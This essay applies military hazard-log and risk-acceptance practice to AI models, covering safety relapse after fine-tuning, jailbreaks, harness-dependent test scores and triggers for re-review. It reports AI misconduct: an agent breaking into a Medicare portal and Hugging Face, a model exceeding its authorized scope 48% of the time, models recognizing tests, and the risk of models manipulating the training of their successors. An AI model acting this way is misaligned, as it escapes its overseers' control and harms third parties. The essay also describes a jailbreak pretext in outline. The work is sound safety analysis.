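*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied a minor fault that is easy to measure. Language models often switch to a wrong answer because the user hints at it, for instance by writing "I believe the answer is B". The researchers applied four published training methods for correcting this to two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used 1,213 multiple-choice questions and always put the hint first.

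All four methods reduced the fault. On Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of it and the other two removed about half. But when the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the fault on either model, so a developer that tested only the original position would have wrongly recorded a successful fix.

Earlier work by the same group had found a few components inside the models that carry the hint to the answer, so the researchers could check whether training had removed the cause of the errors. They found that it had not. Resetting those components in the corrected models eliminated 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting randomly chosen components eliminated at most 12%. AI developers usually can't run this check because they don't know the cause of a bad behavior in this much detail.

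Finally, the researchers trained the corrected models for 125 more steps on harmless instructions. The Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the uncorrected Gemma model also became more suggestible, and after the researchers subtracted that change, the relapse was within the noise. The extra training may have made every model more suggestible rather than specifically undoing the fix. Either way, the risk would have been higher than the level an official had accepted based on the first test.

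The results for dangerous requests are more worrying. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 that were trained further on only 100 harmless examples. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded 86% of the time with one version and 60% with the other. Making each reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut those rates to 35% and 2% without retraining the models, which suggests that they had kept much of their ability to refuse but had stopped using it.

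The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the success rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. This helps a developer that retests after every change, but one that assumes harmless examples can't weaken a model's safety has no reason to retest.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that mixing safety examples into later training doesn't reliably preserve safety, and argues that models easily forget safe answers worded very differently from what they would naturally write. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless questions.

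Verifying that a fix has worked is also hard. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variation in safety results after trivial changes to how models were retrained. A single good result could be partly luck, so a developer should repeat the test several times before recording that a fix works.

The relapse figures come from small open models, and a frontier AI developer can control who retrains a model that it keeps on its own servers. It can also test each version before release. But the developer usually keeps training its own model, so an old behavior could return in any new version.

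### One hazard or a thousand?

Whether a hazard can be closed depends partly on how its log entry is worded. Thacker recommends naming a source, a mechanism and an outcome. With a sharp edge, for example, the edge is the source, bare skin touching it is the mechanism, and a cut is the outcome. For an AI model, the source might be stored information on how to grow a dangerous virus, the mechanism a user getting past the model's refusals, and the outcome an epidemic.

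Suppose a tester finds that a model explains dangerous virology when a user claims to be writing a novel. If the hazard log lists that trick as its own hazard, the developer can train against it, confirm that it no longer works and close the entry within days. After a year the log might hold 300 closed entries, and the model would still contain the same knowledge of virology. A single entry for the knowledge itself would stay open as long as the model had that knowledge.

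A hazard log is more informative with a single entry for the source than with an entry for each trick, because the list of tricks has no end. Many people look for new ways around a model's safeguards, whereas nobody is looking for new ways to bring a truck's fuel and exhaust together. OpenAI could fix every failure that its cyber test found in GPT-6 Astra's refusals and still not know how many others exist. A good log would list the known tricks under the source's entry, with the date of each fix and of the latest retest.

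### What AI companies record and publish

Anthropic's Risk Reports and the system cards that companies publish with their models contain much of what a hazard log would, but not in a form that lets outsiders follow one hazard over time.

| Hazard log data | What outsiders can usually find |
|---|---|
| Hazard and mishap | Threats in Risk Reports, weaknesses described in system cards |
| Initial, target and event risk | A capability threshold, or a word such as "low", but rarely a target |
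| Measures identified and selected | The safeguards in use, but rarely the ones the company rejected |
| Verification | Test results from around the time of release |
| Status, owner and due date | Rarely anything |
| Risk acceptance | The company's conclusion, usually without a name |

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both showed signs of recognizing tests, but Anthropic reported this in separate system cards, in 2025 and 2026. In a hazard log, both findings would be dated and recorded under one entry, with someone responsible for the next step. Instead, readers have to find both system cards and compare results from different tests.

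Incidents have separate records. OpenAI keeps internal incident records, and California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, in most cases within 15 days. The public AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI.

A hazard log is supposed to be started before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident register is started only after an incident. The military links the two by requiring programs to use mishap data when they look for hazards. The public can't see whether AI companies do the same, so after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had listed such an intrusion as a hazard beforehand. If OpenAI's internal record of the break-in had named someone to contact the portal's owner by a set date, the Australian government might have learned of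 it sooner.

Companies have good reason not to publish a full list of unfixed weaknesses, since it would help attackers. The military handles the same problem by giving the government access to the contractor's log without making it public. GAO was then able to publish how many Osprey risks were unresolved and for how long. An AI company could likewise publish the number and age of its open hazards without describing any of them.

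### Should a hazard stay on watch forever?

"Monitor" is the accurate status for many AI hazards. If a developer marked its virology hazard closed, it would be claiming to know that no way past the safeguards remained, and its staff would have less reason to look for one. The Aviationist reports that the Navy's reviewers also called for a "closed loop" in which the Osprey program office continuously identifies and assesses risks, tells users about them, and works on further fixes.

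Treating every unfinished entry as a failure can backfire too. SLDinfo defends the Osprey program by arguing that engineers identified and mitigated its technical problems, in some cases turning them into advantages. Leaders who want a shorter list can close entries more readily without making the aircraft any safer.

The case against permanent monitoring is that it lets people put off decisions, as they did for years with the Osprey. The Navy found that the program office had failed to deal with known risks promptly, "allowing them to accumulate", according to WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025).

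An AI company could accumulate open hazards quickly. If it released eight models a year, each adding five hazards to its watch list, and never closed any, it would be watching 120 hazards after three years. Checking each one monthly would take 1,440 reviews a year, and many of those reviews would probably become a formality.

Monitoring is defensible when someone has accepted the risk and staff know what they are watching for. The entry for the virology hazard could name the person who accepted the risk, the measurement staff track (such as the share of attacks that succeed), and the level at which they have to act. If nobody has accepted the risk, a hazard marked "monitor" is still undecided.

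A company can also shorten its hazard list honestly by retiring old models. Once it stops running a model and deletes the files, nobody can misuse that model, which is about as close to elimination as a general-purpose model gets. If the successor has the same weakness, the entry should move to the new model. But a developer that has published a model's files can never truthfully mark its misuse hazards as eliminated, because anyone can keep a copy and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

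## When must a risk be accepted again after a model changes?

Under MIL-STD-882E, a risk acceptance covers one configuration of a system, used in a particular way in a particular environment. If a change raises the risk, an official has to accept the risk again before exposure continues. This rule is harder to apply to AI because a developer can alter a model every week and keep selling it under the same name.

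### One truck, several acceptances

The Army's supply truck needed two risk acceptances for its fuel line, one for road tests without a heat shield and another for normal service. Suppose the Army then adds heavy armor, the engine runs hotter, and engineers raise the estimated probability of a fatal fire from 5 in 10,000 per truck to 2 in 1,000. The risk is now High, so the component acquisition executive has to accept it before anyone drives an armored truck. The unarmored trucks keep their old acceptance.

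The Department of Defense requires programs to keep safety staff informed of changes to a system, for example by including them in the process that approves those changes. The government also keeps a record of the accepted configuration for the life of the system, so a reviewer can check what the official agreed to.

New information can reopen the decision even if the truck hasn't changed. Mishap reports, drivers' complaints or fires in similar vehicles may show that the team underestimated the risk. The standard is inconsistent about how large the revision must be. One paragraph requires a new acceptance whenever such data show that a risk is higher or lower than previously thought, but the next requires one only if the hazard is new or its risk level has gone up. If the estimated probability of a fatal fire rose from 2 in a million to 9 in 10,000, the risk would stay Serious, so the second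 paragraph wouldn't require a new acceptance, although the expected number of fatal fires among 10,000 trucks would rise from 0.02 to 9.

If the risk rises on equipment already in service and officials don't want to ground it, Gill advises them to set a deadline for funding and installing the fix, and to warn and train operators immediately. An AI developer can usually put the previous version of a model back on its servers within hours, whereas the Army can't strip the armor from thousands of trucks overnight. Refusing a changed model should therefore be less disruptive than grounding a fleet, unless the company has already published the model's files.

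### What can change behind one name

| What changes | Truck | AI model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | New engine | Another round of training |
| Tools | A crane on the truck bed | Access to a web browser or a program that runs code |
| Surrounding software | New engine control software | A program that stores the model's reasoning between steps |
| Permissions | Clearance to drive on public roads | Authority to delete files without asking |
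| Users | Reservists instead of full-time drivers | The public instead of a small group of testers |
| Known ways of using it | Drivers discover a faster way to refuel | Someone posts a prompt that gets past the model's refusals |

The last two can change without any engineer touching the model. The last one can also change without the company's knowledge.

A small change in version number is weak evidence of how much the risk has changed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a test of whether a model would exceed its authorized scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The two findings may come from different tests, so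 they don't prove that the newer model was worse on the same measure. But anyone who assumed that the first result still held for GPT-6.1 Astra would have wrongly judged it ready for release.

Under a military rule, programs should reassess how much control old software has when they connect it to a larger group of systems, even if the software itself stays the same. Similarly, an AI model that drafts emails poses a different risk once a customer lets it send them, even if its weights are identical.

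### One model, two test scores

A test harness is the software that gives a model a task, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI tests, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, published on the same day.

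The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The gap between the two harnesses was large at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
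|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that the company had already found in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

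Puzzle games don't test dangerous abilities, and the harness might affect scores on a test of hacking or virology less. But breaking into a computer network takes many steps, and an attacker has to remember what has already failed, so a better memory would probably help there too. Suppose a company must strengthen its safeguards when a model scores 80% on a hacking test. If the two harnesses made as much difference as they did on the puzzles, the choice of harness would determine whether the rule applied. The signer therefore needs to know which harness produced the score.

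Customers can also build their own harnesses. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, from an outside partner, that let the model write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including planners and small software libraries. A truck's program office approves every modification to the truck, but a company that sells access to a model can't approve every harness its customers build. It could instead accept the risk of the model in the strongest harness its own staff can build, and reopen the decision when someone outside the company builds a stronger one.

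### How the Codex rating aged

In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazard that Codex would help outsiders build weapons or aerospace systems as 1E (Catastrophic and Improbable) because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. It struggled with problems involving four or more related variables, had not correctly solved any task that required coordinating several processes at once, and could not work from a high-level specification such as the requirements for an aircraft. They warned that the risk might increase as the model advanced, and listed continuous evaluation of its abilities as the way to check their controls.

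OpenAI's best models no longer had those limits in 2026. For one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, added separate programs for combat and for moving guards, and checked their predictions against what it saw. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed that rating in September.

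This removes the stated reason for the old rating, but it doesn't establish a new one because none of it measures how much Astra could help somebody build a missile. Under the Codex decision table, changing the rating from Improbable to Remote would move the hazard from a management review to upper management, and changing it to Occasional would mean stopping.

The name "Codex" has also changed meaning. In 2022 it referred to a language model, but by 2026 OpenAI was using it for a product that runs newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. If a hazard log entry contained only "Codex, 1E, accepted", a reader couldn't tell that the acceptance covered a much weaker system. The entry would need the model version, the harness, the tools and the date.

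### Use inside the company is exposure

The military requires risk acceptance before a test because testers can get hurt. AI developers' staff are also exposed to a model before its release. Outsiders are exposed too, as Hugging Face and Services Australia were.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in certain situations, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. One reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), is that models working inside an AI company could manipulate how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. A sign-off at public release would come too late to address that hazard.

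In 2026, OpenAI had to reopen a decision about internal use. It had given some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The military's rule on field data should work the same way. The case also shows why the first group of users should be small, since tests done beforehand can miss problems.

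The companies' rules for internal deployment are improving, but they are hard to check from outside. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers misalignment risks during internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, calls that much better than the previous version but objects that the framework doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic's August report has a section on its review before internal deployment. In a list that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule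 they set.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further than current law at the end of November 2026. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and regulators could block either step. This would be close to the military's rule that a risk must be accepted before anyone or anything is exposed to it.

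A rule that ties risk acceptance to a configuration is hard to apply during training, because the weights change continually and an acceptance tied to them would be out of date within minutes. The environment can stay fixed, though, so an official could accept the risk of a training run in a specified environment, with no internet access and no working credentials, for any weights the run produces up to a set level of ability. A change to the environment, or a test score above that level, would void the acceptance. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI worked on the environment by tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

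### What reopens a decision now

The main frameworks use different mixtures of triggers:

- **Anthropic** relies mostly on the calendar, through its regular Risk Reports, and on capability, through the separate analyses it publishes for significantly more capable models. The company revised its rules for these separate analyses in May 2026. Its recommendations for the industry would let a developer cover a broad category of models with one analysis instead of writing one for each release.
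- **OpenAI** assesses each new frontier model before release. Its 2025 framework also calls for reassessment when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or when a significant change in how the company offers a model, such as publishing its weights, makes the old reports inapplicable.
- **Google DeepMind**, in its September 2025 framework, assessed a new frontier model before its first release and assessed later versions if they had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better.
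- **The EU's Code of Practice** tells a signatory to update its safety report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Its examples include further training, new tools, new uses, serious incidents involving similar models and better testing methods. For a company's most capable models, an update is due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

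The EU's list is the closest to the military's because it covers changes in the model's surroundings and in what people know, as well as changes in the model itself. But it still applies only when the company judges that something "material" has happened.

Earlier frameworks gave more specific numbers for when to retest. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months. In 2024 the company admitted finishing one round three days late and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power could become dangerous. Anthropic conceded that it couldn't make that prediction confidently with its methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than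 doubled, but the 2025 version dropped that figure. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training.

There were good reasons to drop these triggers. Astra's two scores came from the same weights, so a rule based on training compute would have missed the difference between them. But a company can more easily argue that an improvement wasn't significant than that a doubling didn't happen, so outsiders now have less basis for challenging a decision not to reassess.

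### Time, capability or any change

The work each kind of trigger creates depends on how often a model changes. In an invented example, a company makes 250 changes a year to a model's weights, tools or software, and a full review takes 300 staff hours. The company could hold a full review after every change. Or it could run a two-hour set of automated tests after each change and hold a full review only when a score rises past a limit, which happens ten times a year.

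| What triggers a full review | Full reviews a year | Staff hours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | 2 | 600 | A dangerous change could stay in use for almost six months |
| Automated tests show a large gain | 10 | 3,500 | Anything the tests don't measure |
| Any change | 250 | 75,000 | Little on paper, but reviewers would soon stop reading closely |

Reviewing every change to one model would take about 40 full-time people, who would spend most of their time on changes that don't matter.

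A fixed review schedule takes little effort to follow and is hard to manipulate. It is also the only one of the three triggers that requires another review when the model hasn't changed but users have learned new techniques. But six months is a long time between reviews when rival companies release models every month or two.

Capability triggers direct effort to where the danger is most likely to have grown, but they have several weaknesses. First, small gains can add up without a review. If a review requires a gain of ten points since the last update, five updates of nine points each would add 45 points without triggering one, so the company should measure from the last version that someone formally accepted. Second, a trigger stops working when scores approach a test's maximum. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves its successors almost no room to set off a trigger tied to that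 test. Third, the company has an incentive not to find a large gain. GovAI reports that Anthropic cited this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy, since crossing a threshold under the old rules would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

An optional task in MIL-STD-882E has the contractor check every proposed engineering change, including temporary ones, for new or altered hazards. Only changes that create a hazard or raise a risk need an official's sign-off. An AI company could similarly run automated tests on every change to the weights, tools or permissions, and refer changes that show large gains to the risk staff. It could also give every acceptance an expiry date. In the example above, adding two scheduled reviews would bring the total to 4,100 hours, or about two full-time staff.

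The risk staff should decide which changes are too minor for a full review, just as they should decide risk ratings. If the product team decided, it could call almost any change routine.
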